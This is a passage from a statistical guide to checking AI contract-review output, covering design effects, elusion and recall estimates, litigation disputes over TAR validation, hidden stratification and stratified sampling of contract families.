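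The effect on the estimate follows from the variance of a sum. Give each answer the value 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each value has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of answers from the same contract has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). A contract with m answers contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its error count is

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

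Without the correlation, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and it also applies to the error rate across all the sampled contracts. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would provide the same information.

With 25 answers per contract and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Checking 150 contracts in full gives 3,750 answers, which provide as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. If 150 of the answers are wrong, the error rate is 4%. The Wilson interval is 3.4% to 4.7% without adjusting for the correlation, and widens to 3.0% to 5.3% with the effective sample size.

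Sampling whole contracts can still take less time. At the five minutes per page assumed earlier, reading 150 contracts of 18 pages takes 225 hours. If the team instead drew 1,100 single answers and 70% of them were "not found", the checkers would have to search about 700 different contracts. Even if each search took half as long as a full read, the total would be more than 500 hours.

The correction isn't needed for a single question, because each contract contributes only one answer. The 150 contracts give 150 answers to the consent question, and the ordinary interval applies. If all 150 are right, the rule of three supports an error rate below 2% for that question. The effective sample of 1,100 applies only to the average over all 25 questions.

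Ning and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, checked what a language model had extracted from news articles and notices about the Australian electricity market. In 17 of 20 articles, they found at least one extracted element that the source didn't support, and they gave a Wilson interval of 64% to 95% for that share. For the notices, they found 14 errors in 75 judgements across seven fields, but gave no interval for the overall error rate because the fields within one notice are correlated.

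No standard value of ρ exists for contract review, and values from other work with language models vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a test with 14 subject categories. The median ρ was 0.001, but each category had about 859 questions, so the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5.

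A team can estimate the design effect from its own sample by calculating each contract's error rate and dividing the variance of those rates by p(1 − p)/m, the variance expected if errors were independent. Here p is the overall error rate and m is the number of answers per contract. If p is 4% and m is 25, the expected standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 7.2 points, the design effect is (7.2/3.9)², or about 3.4.

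With few contracts, even the corrected interval is slightly too narrow, because the estimate of ρ is itself uncertain. Anglin simulated this with people who had each written about 30 texts. With 20 people, intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. Multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² to adjust for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. The value of t comes from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people (here, contracts) minus one. The adjustment is negligible for 150 contracts, but for 20 it reduces the effective sample size by about 12%.

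The correlation can be much stronger between contracts that share a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect on a test whose maths problems are generated from templates by changing the details. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because ρ was about 0.74. Intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with 10. The figures may differ for contracts, but a team that picks ten suppliers and checks ten contracts from each also risks calculating intervals that are too narrow.

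The design effect comes from drawing answers in groups. If the team draws single answers at random from the whole table, it doesn't need to correct for it, even if half the contracts share a template. This holds only for the table it sampled, because the next batch may contain other templates.

### A validation framework from litigation

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent guide to such checks. It comes from litigation and describes how a legal team can show a court that its AI-assisted search for relevant documents was good enough. Three of the five authors work for the software vendor Relativity. Their formulas are standard and anyone can check them, but their praise of the technology calls for more caution. For example, they state without citing evidence that suitably configured language models are more consistent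 than human review teams.

The framework begins with a written plan. Before the review, the team records its targets, the confidence level and margin of error it will accept, who will check the sample, and what result will trigger further work. The team also estimates prevalence from an early random sample.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing language models before and after the full run. Lawyers first refine the prompt on a small, varied set of documents. They then test it on a fresh random sample, typically about 1,000 documents, and run it on the whole collection only if the results meet the plan's criteria. The team may have to test again if the prompt or model changes, or if the collection changes substantially.

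For the final test, the team defines a search that covers every reviewed document and draws one random sample from the results. Qualified reviewers judge the sample without knowing how the AI classified each document, then recheck the disagreements and log every decision they change. The team then calculates precision, elusion and recall with their intervals, and documents the method and results. If the team mainly wants to know precision and elusion, it can instead draw separate samples from the reported and the discarded documents.

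In the worked example, a team draws 1,600 documents from a collection of one million. The AI had marked 448 of them as relevant, and the reviewers agree on 350, so precision is 78%, plus or minus 3.8 points. Of the other 1,152 documents, 50 are relevant, so elusion is 4.3%, plus or minus 1.2 points. These are Wald intervals, but with counts this large the Wilson interval is almost the same (3.3% to 5.7% for elusion).

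Ahmadia and colleagues also point out that estimating recall to within 5 points takes a sample containing 385 relevant documents, because recall is a share of the relevant documents. Many practitioners believe that checking any 385 documents is enough. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the sample needs about 19,250 documents. Contract teams can easily make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 7.2% of the contracts had a most-favoured-nation clause, so a random sample of 385 contracts would include about 28 with the clause. Anglin gives a similar case, in which a model finds 88% of 30 real instances and the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 72% to 96%.

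Most of the framework carries over to contracts, especially the test before the full run, which can expose a badly worded question before the software applies it to 4,000 contracts. The sample sizes carry over less well. Reading 1,000 contracts of 18 pages each would take about 1,500 hours, and a company with 4,000 contracts would be reading a quarter of them. Ahmadia and colleagues prefer one overall result because a court judges a production of documents as a whole. A contract team needs a separate result for each question, but one random sample of contracts can supply the results for all 25 questions.

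### Fixed percentages and convenience samples

A fixed percentage is a bad way to choose a sample size, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of checks. Many teams still check 10% of everything. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in human document review, a senior reviewer commonly rechecks 5% to 15% of each person's work, which may be a sensible way to supervise people.

| Answers in the batch | Checked at 10% | Errors the batch could still contain after a clean check (95% bound) | As a share of the batch |
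|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 28 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 28 | 0.03% |

If a company checks 10% of a batch of 100 answers and finds no errors, it has learned almost nothing about the error rate, because it has checked only 10 answers. Checking 10% of a batch of 100,000 means checking 10,000 answers, which gives a far more precise estimate than most companies need.

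A fixed sample size can also mislead. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article by an employee of the e-discovery vendor Epiq, compares two document reviews. In each, the team samples 383 documents from a discard pile of 100,000 and finds 5 relevant ones, so the pile probably holds between 400 and 3,000. In the first review, the team had already found 30,000 relevant documents, so missing another 3,000 would be a modest loss. In the second, it had found only 4,000, so it might have missed over 40% of the total. The article recommends deciding the largest number of misses the team could tolerate and calculating the sample size from that. For the second review, the team would need to sample 1,078 documents and find no more than 7 relevant ones.

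Convenience samples, made up of answers the checkers picked because they were easy to reach, cause a more serious problem. Examples are the first rows of the table, contracts a colleague already had open, or rows chosen by scrolling and clicking "at random". Suppose the first 400 rows come from one supplier's clean electronic files and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 3,600 have an error rate of 6%. The true overall rate is 5.5%. If the checkers review only the first 400 rows and find the 4 errors, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 0.4% to 2.5%, well below the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. Checking more rows from the same supplier, if there were any, would make the interval narrower but no more accurate.

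Weighting can't always correct such a sample. Qiu also studied a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects. One sampling plan picked a single project and drew 40 tasks from it, but only three projects had that many. Tasks from the other nine could never be selected, so no weighting of the sample could give an unbiased estimate for the whole test. Weighting also can't correct for contracts that the checkers would never have opened.

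## Estimating what the AI missed

Checking the clauses that the AI reported shows how many of them are real, but not how many the AI missed. Suppose the company's lawyers go through all 800 contracts with a reported consent clause and confirm 760 of them. They know nothing yet about the other 3,200 contracts. The AI found every consent clause if none of those contracts has one, but only 760 of 3,960, or less than a fifth, if they all do. To estimate recall, somebody has to look for the clause in contracts where the AI answered "not found".

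### Sampling the "not found" answers

The team lists all 3,200 "not found" answers to the consent question and draws a random sample from the list, as described in the previous section. These answers have no quoted passage to confirm, so the checker has to search each contract, including its schedules and amendments. At five minutes a page, reading 300 contracts of 18 pages in full would take 450 hours. A checker looking for only one clause may need half that.

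A keyword search for "change of control" or "consent" would be faster, but it mostly finds clauses with the usual wording, and the AI has probably found most of those already. The clauses the AI missed are more likely to use unusual wording, so a keyword search would underestimate the elusion rate. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment used keyword searches and found far fewer documents than they believed they had.

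Some contracts in the sample will be illegible or incomplete. Relativity's software counts a document that the reviewer skipped as a miss. That is a sensible default for contracts too, because nobody can then improve the result by skipping difficult files.

### From misses to recall

In the running example, the team draws 200 of the reported clauses and 300 of the "not found" answers.

| AI's answer | Contracts | Sampled | Result of the check | Estimate for all contracts |
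|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause reported | 800 | 200 | 190 right (95%) | 760 clauses found |
| "Not found" | 3,200 | 300 | 9 misses (3%) | 96 clauses missed |

The 4,000 contracts therefore contain about 856 consent clauses, and the AI found 760 of them:

recall = clauses found / (clauses found + clauses missed) = 760 / (760 + 96) = 89%

An estimate based on only nine misses is imprecise. The exact 95% interval for 9 in 300 is 1.4% to 5.6%, or between 44 and 180 missed clauses. Recall is 95% (760/804) with 44 misses and 81% (760/940) with 180. The team can therefore report a recall of about 89%, with an interval of roughly 81% to 95%.

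This interval treats the 760 as a known number, but it is also an estimate from a sample. The exact interval for 190 out of 200 runs from 91.0% to 97.6%, or 728 to 781 real clauses. Combining the lowest number of clauses found with the highest number missed lowers the bottom of the recall interval only from 81% to 80%, so extra checks are more useful among the "not found" answers. If the team doubled that sample to 600 and found 18 misses, the recall interval would narrow to between 83% and 93%.

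### Why a 3% elusion rate is not 97% recall

Ahmadia and colleagues say people commonly make the error of subtracting the elusion rate from 100% and calling the result recall. Elusion and recall have different denominators, so the relationship between them depends on how common the clause is. The table below keeps precision at 95% and elusion at 3%, and changes only the number of contracts in which the AI reports a clause.

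| Clauses reported | Of these, real | "Not found" answers | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 60 | 97% |
| 800 | 760 | 3,200 | 96 | 89% |
| 100 | 95 | 3,900 | 117 | 45% |

Subtraction gives the right answer only in the first row, where about half of the contracts have the clause.

Ahmadia and colleagues give an example from litigation with a much lower elusion rate. A collection has 500,000 documents, and an early random sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are relevant. The review marks 8,500 as relevant. Reviewers then sample 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. At that rate, the review missed about 3,290 relevant documents and found about 6,710 of the 10,000, so its recall is 67%. The interval for elusion, 0.35% to 1.2%, corresponds to 1,720 to 5,900 missed documents and a recall between 41% and 83%.

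Part of this interval's width comes from the method, although they call it an unavoidable consequence of having so few relevant documents. Nobody in the example checks the 8,500 documents that the review marked as relevant. The calculation fixes the total at 10,000 and subtracts the misses, so a higher estimate of misses also means a lower estimate of relevant documents found. If reviewers had sampled the 8,500 and confirmed that about 6,710 were relevant, the interval would have been about 53% to 80%. The total of 10,000 is also an estimate. If only 1.5% of the collection were relevant, the same ten misses would imply a recall of 56%. Sampling both the reported clauses and the "not found" answers, as in the consent example, avoids relying on an earlier estimate of the total.

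Rare clauses remain difficult with any method. Suppose the AI reports an exclusivity clause in 60 of the 4,000 contracts, and 54 of the reports are right. The team checks 300 of the 3,940 "not found" answers and finds no misses. By the rule of three, there could still be almost 40 misses among the 3,940, so recall could be as low as 58%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the team would have to rule out seven or more misses. That would take almost 1,400 checks with no misses, which is more than a third of the "not found" answers.

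### The dispute over sampling only the discarded documents

Lawyers in US litigation have argued for years about which documents to sample when they estimate recall. Large companies often use technology-assisted review (TAR) to find the documents they must hand to the other side. In the version at the centre of the dispute, software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers label the highest-ranked ones as relevant or not, and the software learns from each decision and ranks the rest again. The reviewers stop when they rarely find another relevant document. By then there are three piles: documents labelled relevant, documents labelled not relevant, and documents nobody has read.

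A discard-only test samples only the unread pile. The team estimates how many relevant documents are in that pile, adds the number that reviewers labelled relevant, and treats the sum as the total number of relevant documents. Recall is the number labelled relevant divided by that total.

The vendors offer this test for practical reasons. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* explains that it requires less labelling when many high-ranked documents are still unread and is faster early in a project. The test leaves out documents that reviewers have already labelled, because these did not escape review. Consilio's *Validating GenAI-Assisted Review Results* (2024), a blog post by an e-discovery company, describes elusion testing as an ordinary prevalence estimate for the unread documents. It recommends the test as evidence of whether a review by people, keyword searches or generative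 AI was adequate. The test is useful for checking whether the reviewers stopped too early.

Neither Consilio nor Relativity claims that the narrow test is enough on its own. Consilio also describes testing the software against a few thousand documents that knowledgeable people have labelled. Relativity recommends a broader test, with a sample from the whole project, to anyone unsure which to choose. But the broader test has the same main weakness as the narrow one, because nobody rereads sampled documents that reviewers have already labelled.

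The best-known alternative comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), an antitrust case against chicken producers. Magistrate Judge Gilbert and Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master and a specialist in such reviews, signed an order requiring the parties to sample all three piles: 500 documents that the review identified as relevant, 500 that reviewers labelled not relevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from reading. The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of their original pile or earlier labels. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all of them.

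To calculate recall, the party multiplies the size of each pile by the share of relevant documents in its sample, then divides the result for the first pile by the sum of all three results. This tests the whole review, including the reviewers' decisions. The order applies the same kind of test when people read every document without the software, with a sample of 2,500 documents from the pile they labelled not relevant.

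*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest of the e-discovery company ILS, uses an invented example to show how much the two methods can differ. The example uses the sample sizes from the chicken case.

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Labelled not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
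| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

The discard-only calculation gives recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three piles, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Forrest's table has an addition mistake that puts the 605,000 total at 530,000, but his 37% uses the correct sum. The example is extreme. Most of the drop comes from assuming that 40% of the documents labelled not relevant were in fact relevant. If that share were 4%, recall would be 67%.

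Both kinds of labelling error raise the discard-only figure, because a wrongly accepted document counts as found and a wrongly rejected one drops out of the total. How much they raise it is an open question. Forrest cites *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), which applied both methods to a real review of 169,000 documents.

| Recall from the discard-only test | Recall from sampling all piles | Difference in points |
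|---|---|---|
| 94% | 65% | 29 |
| 91% | 55% | 36 |
| 89% | 69% | 20 |
| 67% | 42% | 25 |
| 40% | 24% | 16 |

These differences are large, and a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. But Forrest presents the five pairs as "some instances", so they may not be typical. They also all come from one document collection. Grossman, one of the paper's authors, helped create the three-pile method. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want the stricter test.

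Two large cases have since dealt with the question. In one, about insulin prices, the defendant Express Scripts, which manages prescription-drug benefits, wanted its test to exclude documents that had gone through quality control. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), Magistrate Judge Singh was concerned that this would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable" results. She ordered Express Scripts to follow the method from the chicken case, including a sample from the full set of documents. She did not rule out discard-only tests in general. In the passage Forrest quotes, she says she is reluctant to impose the other side's methods and bases her decision on the limited record before her.

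The other case is a group of lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) requires Uber to disclose its recall and prevalence and the quantities it used to calculate them, which lets the plaintiffs redo the arithmetic. Forrest, citing an order of May 3, 2024, writes that the court also rejected a discard-only test and required samples from the same three piles. The docket number he gives, 2:23-md-03080, belongs to the insulin case, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Case Management Order #24* confirms. Uber's is 3:23-md-03084.

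The courts haven't settled on one method. Ahmadia and colleagues list *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) among the decisions that describe the elusion test as useful. The *Joint Status Report* (2026) from another lawsuit shows that the parties were still asking a court to decide their "TAR validation methodology" in July 2026. The same month, in a dispute between Uber and the Federal Trade Commission, a judge considered the agency's request for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked as not relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) reports that he thought the request "has merit", but refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% so close to the deadline.

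### What carries over to contracts

When an AI answers the consent question for every contract, its results are either reported clauses or "not found". Nobody has rejected anything by hand, so the large gaps that O'Halloran and colleagues measured, which depend on reviewers' mistakes, have little bearing on contract software. A team still has to sample the reported clauses. If it assumed that all 800 were right, it would calculate a recall of 800/896, or 89%, which is close to the earlier figure only because precision in the example is high. If just 60% of the reports were right, the assumption would still produce 89%, but the actual recall would be 480/576, or 83%.

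Once people start correcting the table, there is a third pile, the reports they rejected. Suppose reviewers go through all 800 reports and change 60 of them to "not found", but 20 of those 60 were real consent clauses. The table now reports 740 clauses and misses 116, including those 20, so its recall is 740/856, or 86%. A sample from the AI's original 3,200 "not found" answers can't include any of the 20. To measure the table that the company will use, the team has to sample from the current 3,260 "not found" answers. It could also check the 60 rejected reports separately, as the chicken order does with a sample of the documents that reviewers labelled not relevant.

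The chicken order describes recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not proof of one. That range is a poor target for contracts. Whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates also matters under the order, because in a lawsuit a missed email may repeat what ten others show. A consent clause usually matters to one supplier relationship, so finding one in another supplier's contract doesn't make up for missing it. If a buyer needs every consent before closing a deal, 80% recall means a fifth of the consents are missing from its list.

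An AI can also capture only part of a clause. Suppose that 20 of the 190 reports counted as right quote the consent requirement but leave out an exception, such as one for sales within the same corporate group. That would be about 80 of the 800 reports. Recall is 89% if the team counts them as found, but 79% (680/856) if it counts only complete clauses. The team should report partial captures separately, because a user of the table can repair them by reading on from the quoted passage, but has no passage to start from when the AI misses the whole clause.

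Sampling the "not found" answers also can't catch a miss in a contract where the AI quoted an irrelevant passage instead of the real clause. If this happened in 4 of the 10 wrong reports in the sample, it would add about 16 misses and lower recall to 760/872, or 87%. The AI may also report only one of two consent clauses in a contract. A checker who only compares the quoted passage with the question will notice neither problem, so at least some of the contracts with a reported clause need a full search too. Likewise, a contract with no risk flag, or a green one, is in effect a "not found" answer about risk, so the team has to sample those contracts to estimate how many risks the AI missed.

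Finally, the "not found" pile is different for each question, so the 300 contracts drawn for the consent question are not a random sample of those where the AI found no renewal date. A random sample of whole contracts avoids this problem because it can be used for every question. With 500 contracts, the team could expect about 107 to have a consent clause and the AI to have found 95 of them. The exact interval for recall would be 81% to 94%, about as good as that from the two separate samples. For a clause that appears in only 2% of contracts, the same 500 would include about ten examples. If the AI found nine of them, its recall could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

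## Why a random check can pass a systematic failure

A random sample includes systematic errors in proportion to their number, whatever caused them. If a tool gets K of the N answers in a list wrong and the team draws n answers at random, the sample will contain K × n/N wrong answers on average. In the consent example, the team drew 300 of the 3,200 "not found" answers, so it could expect to see about one in eleven of the misses. The estimated elusion rate is correct on average even if nobody thought of the template, scanner or missing schedule behind the misses. A targeted check lacks this advantage because it covers only the causes somebody suspected.

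Even so, a table can pass a random check while the tool misreads every contract from one supplier.

### Groups too small to appear in the sample

Suppose the AI misses the consent clause in 20 contracts that share a template. Any one of them stays out of the sample with probability 1 − 300/3,200, or about 91%. If it does, the computer has drawn all 300 answers from the other 3,199, so a second affected contract stays out with probability 1 − 300/3,199, and so on. The chance of drawing none of K affected answers is therefore

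(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − K + 1)) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

The approximation works well when the affected answers are a small part of the list. For the 20 contracts, it gives 0.906^20, or 14%.

| Wrong answers in the group | Chance that 300 of 3,200 include none | Chance that 400 of 100,000 include none |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | under 0.1% | 73% |
| 20 | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 61% | 98% |

The right-hand column is for a team that draws 400 answers from the whole table rather than from one question. If all 400 are right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the overall error rate. But 80 missed consent clauses are only 0.08% of the table, so the sample will probably contain none of them. A random sample is much more likely to catch a fault that spoils whole contracts. If bad scans made all 25 answers wrong in 80 contracts, the table would have 2,000 wrong answers, and a sample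 of 400 would almost certainly include at least one.

Tekin's test on CUAD contains an extreme case. The data he used to choose the model's settings had no example of a source code escrow clause, which lets a customer obtain a program's source code if the supplier fails. As a result, the model could not report such a clause in any contract. Only one of the 102 test contracts had one, so 101 of the model's 102 answers were still correct. A random check of 30 of the 102 answers would miss the one error 71% of the time.

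### Errors that disappear in the average

A larger group will normally appear in the sample, but the overall result can still look acceptable. The team found nine misses in 300 checks, which suggested 96 misses among the 3,200 answers. Suppose there really are 96, and 80 of them come from one supplier's template. The AI misreads this template and answers "not found" for all 80 contracts that use it.

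| | "Not found" answers | Misses | Elusion rate | Expected misses in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's template | 80 | 80 | 100% | 7.5 |
| All other contracts | 3,120 | 16 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Total | 3,200 | 96 | 3% | 9 |

About seven or eight of the nine misses in the sample therefore come from the template. If the company accepts an estimated elusion rate of up to 5%, the table passes. The estimated recall of 89% also hides the failure, because the AI found 98% of the consent clauses in the other contracts (760 of 776) and none of the 80 in this supplier's.

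A stricter company might require the whole confidence interval to be below 5%. The sample of 300 would fail that test, because its interval goes up to 5.6%. But if the team checked 600 answers and found 18 misses, the interval would end at 4.7% and the table would pass. That result would be correct, since the true rate is 3% and the limit applies to the number of misses, however they are distributed.

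The sample contains evidence of the template failure, but a team can easily miss it. If the checkers record only "right" or "wrong", their totals will be 291 right and nine wrong, which doesn't show that most of the misses share a template. The checkers may not notice the pattern as they work, either, because in a random order one of this supplier's contracts comes up about every 40 contracts, or once in 30 hours of work at 45 minutes per contract. If three people share the sample, each will see only two or three of them.

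A single oversight can cause hundreds of errors. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction software on 100 artificial documents designed to be difficult. One is a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. Software that overlooks this note takes outdated values from the original table and can get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong, or 7.7%. A random check of 50 fields would find about four of these errors, but the reviewer would have to trace the values back to the old table to see that they share a cause.

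### Errors with unequal costs

An error rate counts every miss equally. Suppose a missed consent clause costs $2,000 to sort out with an ordinary supplier and $500,000 with a supplier the company can't replace. If all 96 misses concerned ordinary suppliers, they would cost $192,000. Another tool might miss only ten clauses, all in contracts with irreplaceable suppliers. Its elusion rate would be about a tenth of the first tool's, but its misses would cost $5 million, 26 times as much.

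Auditors face the same problem with large and small sums. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish standard on audit sampling, gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. Auditors often group items by value so they can put more effort into the large ones. Value is a less reliable guide for contracts, because a company may depend on a cheap software licence and barely notice the loss of an expensive cleaning contract.

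The kind of mistake also matters. Yadav and Gurugubelli compare an invented liability cap, which a company might rely on for months, with a non-compete clause from which the model dropped the words "within 50 miles". Each counts as one error, but the invented cap gives the company false confidence about its possible losses, while the omission may hide what the clause prohibits.

### Hidden stratification

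This problem is called "hidden stratification", a term from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses it for data that contains subgroups nobody has labelled. A model can perform badly on one of these subgroups with little effect on its overall score. For example, a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed.

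In another of their examples, a model scored 0.87 at detecting collapsed lungs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on patients who had not yet been treated, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The overall score hid this because 80% of the cases had a drain. Contract software might similarly rely on the heading "Change of Control" and fail when a supplier puts the clause under "Termination".

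Those models were image classifiers, but language models have similar gaps. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested four language models on contracts. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present (89.0%), but it missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses, a category that includes liability caps. In *ExtractBench Pro*, LlamaExtract Agentic scored 80.6% overall and 99.0% on documents with special interpretation rules, but 7.1% on the seven documents that consisted of a single very long page. Datalab, a competing service, scored zero on those seven and still scored higher overall (82.5%). All five researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, and they ran each system only once. But for any product, seven documents out of 100 can't lower an average by more than seven points.

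A team can compare groups only if it has recorded the feature that defines them. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on comparing language models, notes that early searches for weak subgroups often relied on recorded features, which may not include the relevant ones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging. A contract team might record the supplier and the year when the errors depend on which law firm drafted the contract or how a price table is laid out. In *CC-OCR V2* (2026), a test of document reading, one typical error was to read table values correctly but match them with the wrong row or column headings.

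### Finding an error and recognising a pattern

A good sampling method can turn up several wrong answers, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will realise they are instances of the same systematic error.

In the collapsed-lung study, a radiologist found the pattern by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that another reviewer might not have seen it, and that rare subgroups are especially easy to overlook. They also used a program to sort the images into clusters based on the model's internal data. On the lung images, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

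One error can suggest where to look for others. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is farther north than London. This suggested that the model associates cold cities with the north, and it later also placed Paris south of Ulaanbaatar. In their method, software proposes further errors that may belong to the same group, and a person confirms or rejects each one. They tested it on online comments, using groups that people had already defined. A few hundred labels were enough to find groups with a shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, but detection of some other groups hardly improved with almost 1,000. Contracts based on one template also share much of their wording, so errors in them may be among the easier groups to find.

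IAASA's auditing standard requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error they find in a sample. They may treat an error as a one-off anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work to make sure that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. A contract team would do well to follow the same rule, because a single miss may be the only sign of a small group of contracts where the AI review is failing.

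However, errors can also seem to form a pattern by chance. Suppose the 3,200 contracts come from 40 suppliers with 80 contracts each, and the nine misses have nothing to do with the supplier. There is still a 62% chance that at least two come from the same supplier, and about a 5% chance that at least three do. Seven from one supplier would be practically impossible. If the team has recorded the supplier, it can be confident about the template failure, but two misses from one supplier are only a reason to check more of that supplier's contracts.

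The more features a team compares, the more false patterns it will see. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) developed a way to filter these out. They split the test questions into two halves and looked in the first for features associated with more or fewer errors. They shuffled the feature labels among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce, then checked the remaining features on the second half. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 36% of 160 questions about linked tables wrong. The error rate was 65% when finding a project's code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one, and this difference appeared in both halves. On a public test of long documents, 20 of 34 features showed a difference of at least 10 points in the first half, but the largest difference fell from 36 points to 5 in the second.

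The filter also removes many real patterns. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A team that finds no pattern in a sample of that size can't conclude that the errors are scattered.

### How large a random sample would have to be

A larger random sample seems the obvious remedy, and it does make a small group more likely to appear. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of K affected contracts, the team sets (1 − n/N)^K to 0.05 and solves for n. For five contracts among the 3,200, this gives 1,443. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived a slightly more accurate formula for election officials who compare electronic results with paper ballots:

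n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

This gives 1,442. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) offers an even simpler rule, n = N × (1 − e^(−3/K)), which gives 1,444.

| Wrong answers in the group | Sample needed from 3,200 | Sample needed from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 117 | about 3,700 |
| 20 | 444 | about 13,900 |
| 5 | 1,442 | about 45,100 |
| 1 | 3,040 | 95,000 |

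The team would have to check 45% of the "not found" answers to be reasonably sure of drawing at least one of the five contracts. At 45 minutes each, that would take about 1,080 hours, compared with 225 hours for the sample of 300.

Even then, the team might not discover the failure. In the election audits that Aslam and colleagues describe, one mismatch would typically prompt a wider investigation. A contract team expects some misses, so one more may not attract attention. If there are five misses from one supplier's template and 16 scattered ones, a sample of 1,442 will contain about two of the five and seven of the 16. Two of nine misses coming from the same supplier could easily be a coincidence.

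A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of averages either. With the 80 contracts, it would only narrow the interval around 3% and make the company more confident about accepting the table. If the team sampled each large supplier separately, a single contract from this supplier would reveal a miss.

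## Sampling by group and weighting the results

In a stratified sample, a team divides the answers into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. This lets the team include answers from every large template and check more answers where it expects more errors. The team then has to weight the results, because some answers were more likely to be selected than others.

### Forming the groups

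Every answer has to belong to exactly one group, and the team has to define the groups before it checks anything. If it defines a group to fit errors it has already found, that group's error rate will look high whatever caused them.

Contract families make the most useful groups because the AI tends to repeat its errors within them. The supplier's name is a rough guide, but one supplier may use several templates, and several suppliers may have copied theirs from the same law firm. A program can find families more reliably by comparing the text. One simple method is to list every run of five consecutive words in each contract, then divide the number of runs that two contracts share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the contracts have 4,000 and 4,200 distinct runs and share 3,600, their similarity is 3,600/4,600, or 0.78. The program puts two contracts in the same family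 if their similarity is above a cut-off, which the team can choose by reading some pairs on either side of it.

A cut-off that is too low merges different templates, so a template that fails may get no checks of its own. Setting it too high only adds extra checks, because it splits one template into several families. A bad scan of a familiar template can also look like a contract unlike any other, because a single misread word changes all five runs that contain it.

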